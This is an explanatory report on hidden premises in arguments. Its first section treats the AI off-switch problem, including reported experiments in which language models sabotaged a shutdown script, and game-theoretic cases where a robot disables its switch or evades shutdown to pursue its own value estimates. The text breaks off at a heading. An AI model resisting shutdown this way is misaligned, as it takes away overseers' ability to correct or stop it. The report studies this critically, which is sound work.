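# How Naive Outsider Questions Expose Hidden Assumptions in Alignment Arguments

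## What a hidden premise is, shown on the question of the off switch

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Researchers have long argued that the problem is hard and that failing at it could be catastrophic. Outsiders tend to respond to these arguments with short questions, and one of the most common is why we could not just switch the machine off. Such a question is naive only in that the person asking does not know the field's standard answers.

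It may still be useful to the people who do know them. Specialists leave out steps when they explain their subject, partly because people who know something tend to overestimate how much others know or will understand, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Someone who never learned to take a step for granted may ask about it. This report examines whether naive questions can expose hidden premises in this way. A hidden premise is a claim that an argument needs but does not state.

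Hidden premises matter more in alignment than in most technical subjects. An engineer who forgets an assumption about wind loads will find out in a wind tunnel test. Alignment researchers run experiments too, but their most important conclusions are about systems more capable than any that exist now, which can't be tested yet. They have to rely on written argument for much of what other fields would test, so a missing premise can go unnoticed for years.

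### Which unstated premises count

Arguments rest on many unstated assumptions, most of them harmless. *The Problem of Missing Premisses* recounts how Robert Ennis, who wrote on critical thinking, sorted these assumptions into three kinds. Backups support a stated premise, and presuppositions are needed for a stated premise to make sense. Hidden premises are the third kind, gap-fillers, which make the conclusion follow.

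The argument "the museum opens on weekdays, so it is open today" has a hidden premise, that today is a weekday. We can check whether the argument depends on this premise by supposing that it is false and the stated premise is true. If today is Sunday, the museum might still be open, but the argument no longer gives any reason to think so. A premise is necessary when the conclusion doesn't follow without it. People on both sides of AI debates tend to forget that losing a necessary premise does not make the conclusion false.

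Logicians disagree about how strictly to take the word "necessary". *Necessary Assumptions* (Plumer, 1999) reports that Ennis and Stephen Norris told teachers not to ask students for logically necessary assumptions, on the grounds that there are none, while the designers of law-school admission tests presume that such assumptions exist and that candidates can find them. One reason for doubt is that more than one premise can usually fill a gap. "The museum opens every day" would also fill the gap in the museum argument. So it is safest to call a premise necessary to an argument as its defenders actually give it, and to leave open that they could repair it another way.

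### The basic argument for AI risk

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a widely used step-by-step version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). In plainer words than the original, it has six steps:

1. People will become able to build AI systems that are very capable and also goal-directed, meaning that they choose actions because of the outcomes they expect from them.
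2. Companies and governments will have strong incentives to build such systems.
3. Building one whose goals match what people intend will be much harder than building one that merely looks good enough to deploy.
4. Some of the systems with unintended goals will seek power over people.
5. This will go on until humanity as a whole has permanently lost power over its future.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity's prospects never recover.

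Steps 3 and 4 rest on two older ideas, whose usual wording comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a machine will have decent goals. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build a brilliant machine with a terrible goal.

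Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The machine could place no value on its own survival and still have a reason to survive, since it will count more sand if it is still running next year.

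Critics have already found gaps in this argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's wording combines the claim that certain means would help with many goals and the claim that many agents will therefore pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because those goals include other people's welfare and the rule of law. Steps 5 and 6 require a third, much stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering everyone else. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the argument and defends the view that agents that reason well about means tend to seek power by default. But Tarsney says the argument for catastrophic risk needs two more premises: that developers will find it hard to remove this tendency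 reliably before deployment, and that superhuman systems seeking power could do catastrophic harm.

### Why not just switch it off?

The newcomer's question is a good challenge to steps 4 and 5. If a system misbehaves, somebody can cut the power and prevent the remaining steps. Alan Turing raised this idea in a 1951 radio talk, imagining that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

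*Why can't we just turn the AI off*, a page for newcomers on the site AISafety.info, gives the field's stock reply. It grants that an off switch might make a system safer, but warns that the AI might want to avoid shutdown and, if capable enough, would succeed. It compares the AI to a parent who doesn't care about living for its own sake but still wants to stay alive to look after a child. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it more briefly by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

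This reply exposes the asker's assumption that the machine, like a toaster, does not take the switch into account. A system with a goal that reaches into the future may well do so, because its actions can affect whether it is shut down. The asker also assumes that somebody will be able to press the switch and will choose to. Gillian Hadfield discusses this second assumption in the talk *Building an Off Switch for AI*, citing a columnist's worry after the 2023 upheaval at OpenAI, where the nonprofit board had looked like an off switch but turned out not to work as one.

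Experiments partly support the first correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the most comprehensive one. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. Three of the most capable models at the time, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the script in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. So a model can treat its own shutdown as an obstacle to a task, and the asker was wrong to rule that out. But much of the resistance looks like confusion about which instruction took priority, and none of the runs involved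 a task in which the model could do serious harm.

The reply also has an unstated assumption, which is easier to miss. It assumes that the agent is certain its objective is right. The parent in the comparison has no doubt about what needs protecting, and the coffee robot is sure that coffee is wanted. An agent with that certainty can see a shutdown only as an obstacle.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what happens without that certainty. In *The Off-Switch Game*, they modeled the situation as a game between a human and a robot that is considering some action. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; announce the action and wait; or shut itself down. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot is designed to benefit the human, but it does not know how much the action is worth to her.

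Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the human, and the robot cannot tell which. Acting at once is worth 1 on average (half of 10 minus half of 8), and shutting down is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who judges correctly, half the time she lets it proceed and the result is 10, and half the time she switches it off and the result is 0. Waiting is therefore worth 5 on average, which is 4 more than acting at once, because half the time she prevents a loss of 8.

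People make mistakes, so suppose the human errs with probability *e*. She then approves a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth ½ × 10(1 − *e*) − ½ × 8*e* = 5 − 9*e*, which is more than acting is worth as long as *e* is below 4/9.

If the robot has no doubt but the average stays the same, it is sure that the action is worth +1. Deferring can never be worth more than that, and each mistaken press lowers its value, so deferring is worth 1 − *e*.

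| Human's error rate | Acting at once | Deferring, robot unsure (+10 or −8) | Deferring, robot certain (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 4/9 (about 44%) | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The certain robot has a reason to disable its switch if there is any chance of human error, while the unsure robot has a strong reason to leave the switch alone unless the human is nearly guessing. In the bottom row she is guessing, so her decision to switch the robot off gives it no information about whether it should be off.

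Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove both halves in general. A robot that thinks the action might be good or might be bad always does best by deferring to a human who never errs. A robot that is certain what the human wants has a reason to override her if she ever errs. They do not recommend deference in every case. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, since the car has little doubt about what to do and the toddler's judgment is poor. Designers also cannot keep adding doubt, because a robot with too little idea of what people want is of little use to them.

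Later models support the reading that the original argument depended on the machine being certain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds, for a fallible human, that the robot leaves its switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. The claim that a machine with a goal will resist shutdown was too strong, and the defensible version is that it will resist when its confidence in its own estimate is high enough relative to its confidence in the person at the switch.

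Besides certainty, the simple argument leaves out the system's other goals. Thorstad gives the example of asking a dog to drop something it wants to eat. The dog drops it because, given the request, it prefers to comply. Likewise, an AI system might do better at its task by staying on and still shut down when asked, if it also values heeding people's requests. To rule this out, a defender of the argument has to make claims about all the goals the system will have and how it weighs them against each other.

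### What the game itself takes for granted

The game has hidden premises too, and most of the literature since 2016 has been about them. The largest is that the robot is already trying to serve the human's interests. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that getting an AI system to do this is a difficult open problem. Without that aim, uncertainty would not give the robot a reason to defer. If a machine is designed to make paperclips and is unsure whether to use steel or tin, a person who objects to making any paperclips gives it no useful information about that choice.

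The human also has to know enough for her decision to be informative. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI who each see only part of the situation. It finds new reasons for the AI to disable the switch, and shows that simple measures meant to make the AI defer can backfire.

How much error the robot will tolerate depends heavily on what it believed beforehand. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an AI assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so he is 90% sure she would like it. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always accurate. If her answer misleads Rob more than about 1.2% of the time, whether because of a bad connection or because she is fooling herself, Rob does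 better by booking without asking. In the example with +10 and −8, the limit was 44%. The two examples differ only in the robot's starting beliefs, and Neth sees no reason to expect designers to get those right when the scheme was meant to spare them from specifying what people want. Neth also doubts that real systems will always maximize expected utility or be sure of updating correctly on what they learn, both of which the proof requires.

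The main published objection is older. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, which comes from the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long skeptical of the approach, adds another option. The robot could avoid shutdown, study people to find out what they value, and act on the result without deferring to anyone. With the numbers above, a robot that could learn whether the action is worth +10 or −8 would get 5, minus whatever it loses by finding out. Deferring to a human who errs a tenth of the time gets it 4.1, so the robot does better to avoid shutdown whenever it loses less than 0.9 by finding out. The original game lacks this option because the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation in their conclusion.

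If the robot learned correctly, evading the switch would do no harm. Arbital acknowledges this, adding that anyone who could specify an uncertainty that reliably resolves into human values would be most of the way to solving alignment. The worry is that a robot could study all the evidence and still settle on the wrong answer because its designers never included the right one among the possibilities. Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a joke about an AI that intends to cover the universe in paperclips and is unsure only about people's favorite color.

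Carey (2017) had already worked through such a case in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. Carey's robot has a 10% chance of containing a sign error in its model of the human's values. In half of those cases, the error leads to a loss of 50 for the human, whatever she orders. That takes 2.5 off the average value of a game whose best possible result is 2. Adding a shutdown order does not help, since the faulty robot calculates that it should ignore the order. Hard-wiring the robot to obey raises the average to 0.9, provided it cannot bypass the button. Carey objects that a shutdown button is meant for when all other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on them.

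The participants in this exchange don't dispute the theorem, but they disagree about whether designers could build a system that meets its conditions. Present evidence favors those who doubt that they could.

### What a question can reveal, and how to tell

People can easily overestimate what a naive question has exposed. The argument may have a gap, so that its conclusion does not follow even from everything the experts believe. The explanation may have a gap, because the experts left out a premise that they hold and can defend. Or the gap may be only in the asker's knowledge, because the premise and a defense of it have been published but the asker has not come across them.

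People asking about the off switch run into all three kinds of gap. Most of them have not heard that staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, which is a gap in their knowledge. The parent comparison relies on an unstated assumption of certainty, which is a gap in the explanation. The argument itself also had a gap, because a machine need not be certain and might then welcome the switch. It took a formal model to show how large that gap was.

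It also matters who asks the question. A novice has no training in the subject or a related one, an adjacent expert is trained in a related discipline but new to the argument, and an insider works in the field and knows its standard arguments. People in all three groups have raised doubts about the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the opinion that an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programmed it to. It comes from a 2015 interview with Facebook's artificial intelligence expert, who was not a novice in computing.

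Four questions help to judge a case. Was the premise necessary? Was it unstated? Did the experts know of it? What did they do when someone asked?

The simple form of the off-switch argument needs the premise that the agent is certain of its objective, but the short versions that newcomers meet leave this premise out. It is harder to say whether experts knew of it. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain, specialists had long known that an agent unsure of its objective can replace the possible objectives with their average and behave exactly as before. This gave them a defensible reason to leave uncertainty out. But the result holds only if the agent can never learn more about its objective, and the experts had stopped noticing that condition. The off switch violates it, because a person reaching for the switch gives the agent information about its objective.

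When the question came up, some specialists took it seriously enough to build a model and publish the conditions for others to challenge. By October 2026, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of whether instrumental convergence appears in a language model during training, treated it as a conditional claim from the start. Outsiders deserve some credit for prompting the work, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they wanted to test informal arguments from a recent public debate, but specialists found the hidden premise.

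## What experts leave out when they explain

In the off-switch case, specialists relied on a result that holds only under a certain condition, which they stopped noticing over the years. Psychologists have studied similar lapses for half a century, mostly with simpler material such as trivia questions, company earnings and surgical procedures. They have good evidence that people who know something misjudge what others know. They are less sure how large the error is, and hardly any of their experiments deal with arguments.

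### Where the term comes from

Economists usually assumed that a better-informed person can predict what a less-informed person will think by setting the extra information aside. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) called the failure to do this the curse of knowledge, a phrase they credit to Robin Hogarth. They wanted to know whether money and practice would eliminate it.

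They had 51 business students read reports on eight real companies and predict what each would earn in 1980. Then they showed the same reports to other students, with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and paid them for guessing the first group's average prediction. The best strategy was to ignore the filled-in figure, but the second group could not. Their guesses mostly fell between the first group's predictions and the actual earnings.

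Camerer and colleagues measured the bias as a share of the distance between the first group's estimate and the actual earnings. Suppose the first group expected earnings of $3.00 a share and the company earned $4.00. An informed student's guess of $3.00 has a bias of 0, a guess of $3.50 has a bias of 0.5, and a guess of $4.00 has a bias of 1.

The report on Diamond Shamrock suggests how the error comes about. It mentioned that an acquisition had cut the company's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would probably cost it less in 1980. Earnings then rose from $3.37 to $3.66. The remark about the acquisition stands out from the rest of the report only to people who know about this rise, because it explains why earnings went up. They can easily suppose that any careful reader would have taken the remark as a hint, even though the first group had not yet seen the rise.

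### Why it happens

Researchers have proposed several reasons why experts leave things out. People may start from what they know and adjust for the other person's ignorance, but not far enough. They may also assume an answer is easy because it comes to mind quickly. With long practice, experts lose access to their own steps. A surgeon who has performed an operation hundreds of times no longer attends to the separate movements and may be unable to list them, even when the surgeon knows the student is a beginner.

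The best-known demonstration comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 Stanford dissertation. *Tappers and Listeners* describes how some participants tapped out the rhythm of a song while others tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to recognize about half of the songs, a figure that Think Insights' *Curse of Expertise* also gives. The listeners recognized 3 out of 120. A tapper hears the melody in her head as she taps and has trouble imagining the taps without it. The dissertation is unpublished, and retellings of it are much easier to find than replications, so the exact numbers should not carry much weight.

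Pamela Hinds (1999) asked experts to predict how novices would perform. According to Think Insights, a consultancy's website, the experts underestimated how many mistakes novices would make and how much time they would need. Hinds also tried several ways of correcting the experts' predictions, but none worked.

Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, found that people overestimated what others knew by more as they learned the answers themselves. In their first experiment, 131 students went through forty trivia questions three times. Each time, they answered a question, saw the correct answer, and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. A separate sample of 100 students had answered 44% of the questions correctly on average. By the third round, the participants could answer 88% of the questions, up from 43%,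 and their average estimate for other students had risen from 53% to 57%. They had also become slightly worse at telling hard questions from easy ones, with the correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty falling from 0.55 to 0.49.

In the second experiment, Tullis and Feder withheld the answers to half of the questions. Estimates for those questions stayed about right on average through all three rounds, while estimates for the others rose. So learning the answers, and not just seeing the questions again, made people overestimate how many others would know them. But people were better at telling hard questions from easy ones when they had seen the answers, probably because an obscure answer is a clue that few people will know it. Knowing a subject gives an expert some useful information about which parts of it are difficult.

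These experiments also tested the idea that people adjust too little from their own knowledge. If this were the full explanation, participants should have kept relying on their own success at a question after it had stopped being a good guide, but they relied on it less and less. In a fourth experiment, with 352 students, about half made their estimates before answering the questions themselves. These students relied less on their own knowledge but were no better at picking out the hard questions. Tullis and Feder conclude that the participants mainly lacked good information about other people and had nothing to use instead of their own experience. They leave open which mechanism explains the overestimates.

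### What surgeons leave out when they teach

Nobody explains anything when answering trivia questions. Studies of surgeons are closer to the problem, because other surgeons can list what a procedure requires and researchers can compare that list with what a teacher mentions. They draw up the list using cognitive task analysis, a structured interview about how an expert does a task. The interviewer asks about the goal, the equipment, the order of the steps, when to do the procedure and when not to, and how to choose between courses of action.

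Clark and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to put in an emergency shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged vessel. Four described the procedure from memory and left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Five had visual aids and surgical instruments to work with, and their descriptions were more complete. The tenth, chosen at random, went through a structured interview and gave a more accurate and complete account than the unaided surgeons did. Since only one surgeon had that interview, the difference may be partly due to the surgeon.

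For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons at the University of Southern California teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. Sullivan's team compared transcripts of the lessons with a standard list of 46 steps that three other surgeons had helped draw up. The last row below is the sum of the rows above it.

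| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Left out, on average | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |
| All steps | 46 | 27.6 | 60% |

When the surgeons did mention an action, they usually named it without explaining it. They described how to perform only 13% of the actions on the list.

People in the field often quote 70% as a general rule. Yates, Feldon and Clark write in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* that experts omit about 70% of the decisions they make when they describe a complex task. The two studies agree on that number for decisions, but it does not hold for steps in general. When surgeons described more basic skills, such as stitching a wound or splinting a hand, they left out between 27% and 40% of the steps on average, depending on the skill. The figure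 for decisions in the cricothyrotomy lessons is also based on only three surgeons and five decisions. Together the surgeons left out 11 of a possible 15, and if one of them had mentioned one more decision, the figure would have been 67%.

The count may also include omissions that are not lapses. A teacher can show a step without describing it, which a transcript will not record, or skip a step because the students already learned it. Surgeons also work differently from one another. In the study of basic skills, all three surgeons named the same step only 30% to 48% of the time, so a list that pools several experts will contain steps that some of them consider optional. These problems inflate the reported rate of forgetting, though they probably do not account for all of it.

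Published instructions have gaps as well. *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development* presents a 29-step checklist for placing a central line, a tube into a large vein. That is at least six more steps than it found in the published literature. The paper also lists 39 points at which the doctor has to make a judgment. Most of these came from a survey of 13 people, which added no new steps.

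The missing steps seem to matter to learners. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to the usual lesson on cricothyrotomy or to a fuller one based on the structured interviews. When the trainees performed the procedure on a model, those who had taken the fuller lesson scored an average of 17.75 out of 19, compared with 15.14 for the others. The groups did not differ significantly on a written test of knowledge, so the fuller lesson seems to have helped people do the procedure more than it helped them answer questions about it.

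There is better evidence that experts leave things out than that teaching the omitted material helps. The trial's design favored the new lesson in some respects. The examiners scored both groups with a checklist drawn from the same interviews as the lesson, and only one group had practiced with that checklist. That group's instructor was also one of the surgeons interviewed. In *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, Feldon and Stowe object more broadly that earlier studies changed the design of the teaching along with its content, so a reader cannot tell which made the difference. The review *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* lists five studies in which trainees' procedural knowledge improved, but none had a control group.

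### How strong the effect is

One of the most cited experiments on the curse of knowledge has not held up well. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom (2007) told adults a story about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. Those who knew that the violin was in the red container gave that container 34% on average, compared with 23% among those who knew only that the violin had moved.

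Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the experiment seven times with a total of 3,074 people and found an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person who knew where the violin was would give the red container the higher rating about 63% of the time with the original effect and about 56% of the time with the smaller one. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The original experiment, with about fifty people in each group, had only a 17% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.20. FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one further attempt, which failed.

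Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt suggest that an effect of this size may hardly matter in everyday life. They add that adults quickly use what they learn about other people's beliefs, particularly in conversation. This is somewhat reassuring for people explaining an argument face to face, but less so for people writing a paper or book, who get no reaction as they write.

The task in the story about Vicki is rather different from explaining, however, because participants know exactly what she saw and only have to keep it separate from what they know themselves. An expert who writes for strangers does not know what they have read. Tullis and Feder found the error in this kind of situation in experiment after experiment, but even there it was modest, at 9 to 12 percentage points in the first experiment.

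The surgeons' omissions are much larger, and misjudging the audience may not be the main cause. Sullivan and colleagues interviewed the three surgeons and let them describe the procedure freely before prompting them. The surgeons had no student to misjudge this time, but they mentioned only 44% of the steps, hardly more than the 40% they had covered when teaching. The comparison is rough with only three surgeons, but it suggests they left out steps that had become automatic.

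### Whether warning experts helps

Reminders to allow for other people's ignorance do not seem to be enough, which suggests that experts are not simply forgetting to do so. In their review of earlier work, Tullis and Feder cite one experiment in which explicit warnings about the bias failed to reduce it, and another in which instructions to focus on the other person's perspective also failed. Rewards and penalties did not help people making accounting judgments. Hinds's attempts to correct the bias did not work either.

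Camerer and colleagues found no benefit from feedback. They told 13 students the right answer after every guess about a company, and these students were as biased as 19 who got no feedback. With so few students and only eight companies, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. The feedback was also just a number, which did not show the students what the other group had failed to see. Comments from readers can be much more specific, and there is evidence that they improve explanations.

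Camerer and colleagues had more success with a market. They put students into groups of nine and let them trade assets whose payout was the first group's prediction, so a student who overestimated that prediction would tend to pay too much. The bias fell by about half. The students still knew the actual earnings, but they could now learn from prices how others judged the same problem, and the less biased traders made somewhat more than their share of the bids and offers.

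In their third experiment, Tullis and Feder stopped the error from growing by showing participants each question together with its answer, without requiring them to answer first. Participants' estimates for other people no longer rose from round to round, although they remained higher for questions with answers than for questions without. An expert about to write an explanation can't easily copy this, since explaining a subject means recalling it.

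When interviewers asked the surgeons specific questions, the share of steps they described rose from 44% to 66%. This is the best evidence here that questions can recover what an expert leaves out, though a third of the steps were still missing. The interviewers had a method and knew what kinds of things experts forget, so the surgical studies don't show whether someone who is merely ignorant of the subject would do as well. Researchers have examined that question in software teams.

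### From steps in a procedure to premises in an argument

Some of this should apply to arguments. An alignment researcher deciding which premises to spell out has to guess what readers already accept, much as the students had to guess who would know an answer. The researcher may also have repeated the argument so often that the conclusion seems to follow directly, as the rise in Diamond Shamrock's earnings seemed to follow from one remark in the report.

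In the cricothyrotomy lessons, the surgeons left out decisions more often than actions. Premises resemble decisions more than actions, because a decision specifies what to do if the patient is in a certain state, and a premise often specifies the condition under which a conclusion holds. The off-switch argument, for example, is missing the condition that the machine can't learn anything more about its objective. If researchers leave out the same kind of thing as surgeons, readers should look for missing conditions before missing facts. But this is a guess by analogy, because nobody in these studies counted premises.

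Surgeons' automatic steps are a weaker parallel to researchers' unstated premises. A surgeon may never have learned a movement in words, while a researcher probably first learned a premise as a sentence and can often restate it when asked. Arguments also have no equivalent of the list of 46 steps. Surgeons can more or less agree on what a cricothyrotomy requires, but more than one premise can fill the same gap in an argument, as in the museum example. So it makes little sense to say that alignment researchers leave out 70%, or any other percentage, of their premises.

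Omissions also have different consequences in surgery and in alignment research. A surgeon who forgets to mention a step still performs it, and the patient's recovery is evidence that the whole procedure works, so the student has received an incomplete explanation of something sound. A researcher who leaves out a premise may be relying on a false one, and there is no patient outcome to reveal the error. The surgical studies are therefore evidence that experts leave gaps in their explanations, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens in experts' arguments.

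*The Curse of Expertise* (Fisher and Keil, 2016) comes closer to that second problem. Fisher and Keil asked people how well they could explain various things, then had them write full explanations. People with more expertise were more confident beforehand, but when they wrote their explanations, they were surprised by how limited their understanding was, even though no outsider had asked them a question. People with more education accurately judged how well they could explain subjects they had picked up informally, but overrated their ability to explain topics from the field they had studied.

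## Software teams that included someone ignorant of the field

Some software engineers believe that a person's ignorance of a subject can be enough to get experts to explain what they would otherwise omit. Their experiments come closest to testing this directly.

These engineers specialize in requirements engineering, which means finding out what a program should do before anyone writes it. Analysts question experts in the subject, such as bankers or doctors, and the program can end up without a feature it needs because the experts never mentioned an assumption. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a review of 75 articles, still lists transferring knowledge from such experts as a key challenge.

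### Berry and the smart ignoramus

Niknafs and Berry (2012), in *The Impact of Domain Knowledge on the Effectiveness of Requirements Idea Generation*, recount how a start-up hired Daniel Berry, a computer scientist, in the mid-1990s. The company was building a hub to connect computers on a network and needed a document describing what its software should do. Berry, who had once worried that the ether in Ethernet cables might evaporate, protested that he knew nothing about networking.

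The company's engineers, nearly all of them hardware specialists, had struggled with the document for four months. Berry asked each of them to list every part of the system and what it did. He compared the lists, found many inconsistencies, and spent a two-hour meeting asking about them and pressing the engineers to resolve them. After four more hours of work, he had a first draft that said what the engineers had been trying to say from the start. The finished specifications took him another two months.

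Berry concluded that the engineers had been using the same words in slightly different ways, and that none of them knew what the others were assuming. A networking expert in the meeting would probably have given each word his own meaning and noticed nothing. Berry had no meanings of his own to fall back on, so every difference looked to him like a contradiction. Similarly, if a word changes meaning between two steps of an argument, the argument depends on the unstated premise that both meanings apply to the same things. Thorstad makes this kind of complaint about instrumental convergence when he says that one wording covers two different claims.

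Berry recommended that every team include at least one expert on the subject and at least one "smart ignoramus", a software expert who knows nothing about the subject, spots contradictions quickly and is willing to look ignorant. In Berry's division of labor, the ignoramuses ask the so-called stupid questions and the subject experts answer them.

P. Burkinshaw had given similar advice a quarter of a century earlier, at a 1969 NATO conference on software engineering in Rome. He suggested getting "some intelligent ignoramus" to read a system's documentation and try the system out, because that person would find holes where the writers had left out essential information. Burkinshaw added that intelligent people don't stay ignorant for long, which makes ignorance a precious resource. Berry learned of the remark only in 2001.

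Berry had other reasons for his view. In 1979 he wrote what he considered his best requirements document, for a statistics program, though he knew no statistics. Looking back, he was most satisfied with that job and the networking job, and less satisfied with the jobs in between, where the analyst had known the subject. He labels his graph of this pattern a plot of gut feelings.

Berry's skill could also explain the networking story, since he knew how to structure software and the engineers, who knew hardware, did not. An equally skilled software analyst who also knew networking might have done just as well. To find out whether ignorance itself helps, researchers would have to vary it while keeping skill the same.

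### Nineteen teams and a word processor

*The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities* describes how Berry and his student Ali Niknafs tried to do this. They first had to find a subject that each participant would know either well or not at all. They tried a university admissions system in a pilot study, but even the students who called themselves ignorant knew something about admissions. They settled on word processing for languages such as Hebrew and Persian, which run right to left but often contain English terms and numerals that run left to right. Computer scientists from the Middle East generally know the problems this causes, while most others in North America have never thought about them.

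Volunteers worked in teams of three, with zero to three members ignorant of the subject. Each team heard a half-hour lecture on reading and writing such text, then spent half an hour listing ideas for what a word processor should do. Niknafs and Berry put all the teams' ideas into one alphabetical list and rated them without knowing which team had produced which idea. An idea was relevant if it had something to do with the subject. It was feasible if it was also correct, well presented and possible to build. A feasible idea was innovative if no product known to the rater already had it. A third expert helped to rate innovation, on which the first two had disagreed more often.

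The first experiment had 19 teams. The mix of ignorant and knowledgeable members had a statistically significant effect on the number of relevant ideas (p = .032) and feasible ideas (p = .015). A p-value of .032 means that if the mix had no effect, differences at least this large would appear in about 3% of such experiments. The mix had no significant effect on the total number of ideas (p = .915) or the number of innovative ones (p = .966). The result for innovation fits poorly with Berry's expectation that outsiders would think of things the field's assumptions rule out.

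Niknafs and Berry called their hypothesis weakly supported, which overstates the evidence. Nine of the 19 teams consisted entirely of ignorant members and only three had none, so the comparison with fully knowledgeable teams depends on those three. They also tested four outcomes, which made a chance finding more likely. A common correction divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of tests, which gives .0125 here, and neither result has a p-value below that.

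### Forty teams

Niknafs and Berry then ran the experiment again to get more teams and a better balance. Together, the two experiments had 40 teams, ten for each mix. The table gives the median number of ideas per team, with the p-value for the effect of the mix in the last row.

| Ignorant members | All ideas | Relevant | Feasible | Innovative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 7.25 | 1.75 | 0.33 |
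| 1 | 16 | 8.25 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 17 | 6.75 | 3.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 31.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 0.67 |
| p-value | .521 | .941 | .181 | .515 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, though the medians seem to favor teams with ignorant members, particularly for feasible ideas. Teams with the same mix varied greatly. One team of three knowledgeable members produced exceptionally many ideas on all four counts. Fully knowledgeable teams averaged 5.05 feasible ideas, well above their median and above the averages for both kinds of mixed team. When Niknafs and Berry left out exceptional teams, the p-value for feasible ideas fell to .054, just above the .05 threshold for significance, while the other three stayed well above it.

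The teams also differed in education. There were too few computing students for the second experiment, so Niknafs and Berry admitted students from other technical fields. The fully ignorant teams had only computer science students, hardly any of them graduate students. The fully knowledgeable teams had one computer science student on average, and nearly all their members were graduate students. Education in computing had a significant effect on the total number of ideas (p = .040), the number of feasible ideas (p < .001) and the number of innovative ideas (p = .013). When the analysis combined the mix of ignorant and knowledgeable members with education and experience, education had a significant effect on all four counts and the mix by itself had none. The rise in the table may therefore come from training in software rather than from ignorance of Hebrew and Persian text.

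Niknafs and Berry say in their abstract that their results are not conclusive but give some support to the idea that mixed teams do better. But in their discussion they say, accurately, that the statistical analysis of the pooled data gives the idea no support. They suggest that the first result may have been a fluke, or that the pooled analysis may have missed a real effect. For example, people with low self-esteem might have been afraid to show their ignorance, and nobody had measured self-esteem.

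The experiments could easily have missed an effect. Niknafs and Berry calculated that 35 teams would be enough, but Aranda, Dieste and Juristo, in *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, estimated that detecting even a medium-sized effect with this design would take over 100. So the pooled result doesn't support Berry's advice, but it is only weak evidence against it.

The experiment was also a poor imitation of what Berry had done at the start-up, where he questioned experts about their own words. The students invented features, which raters counted, but nobody counted the assumptions that came to light. If an ignorant member's question had made two knowledgeable members realize that they meant different things by "the start of the line", the team would have got no credit unless somebody turned the discovery into a new idea.

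### Evidence about complete outsiders

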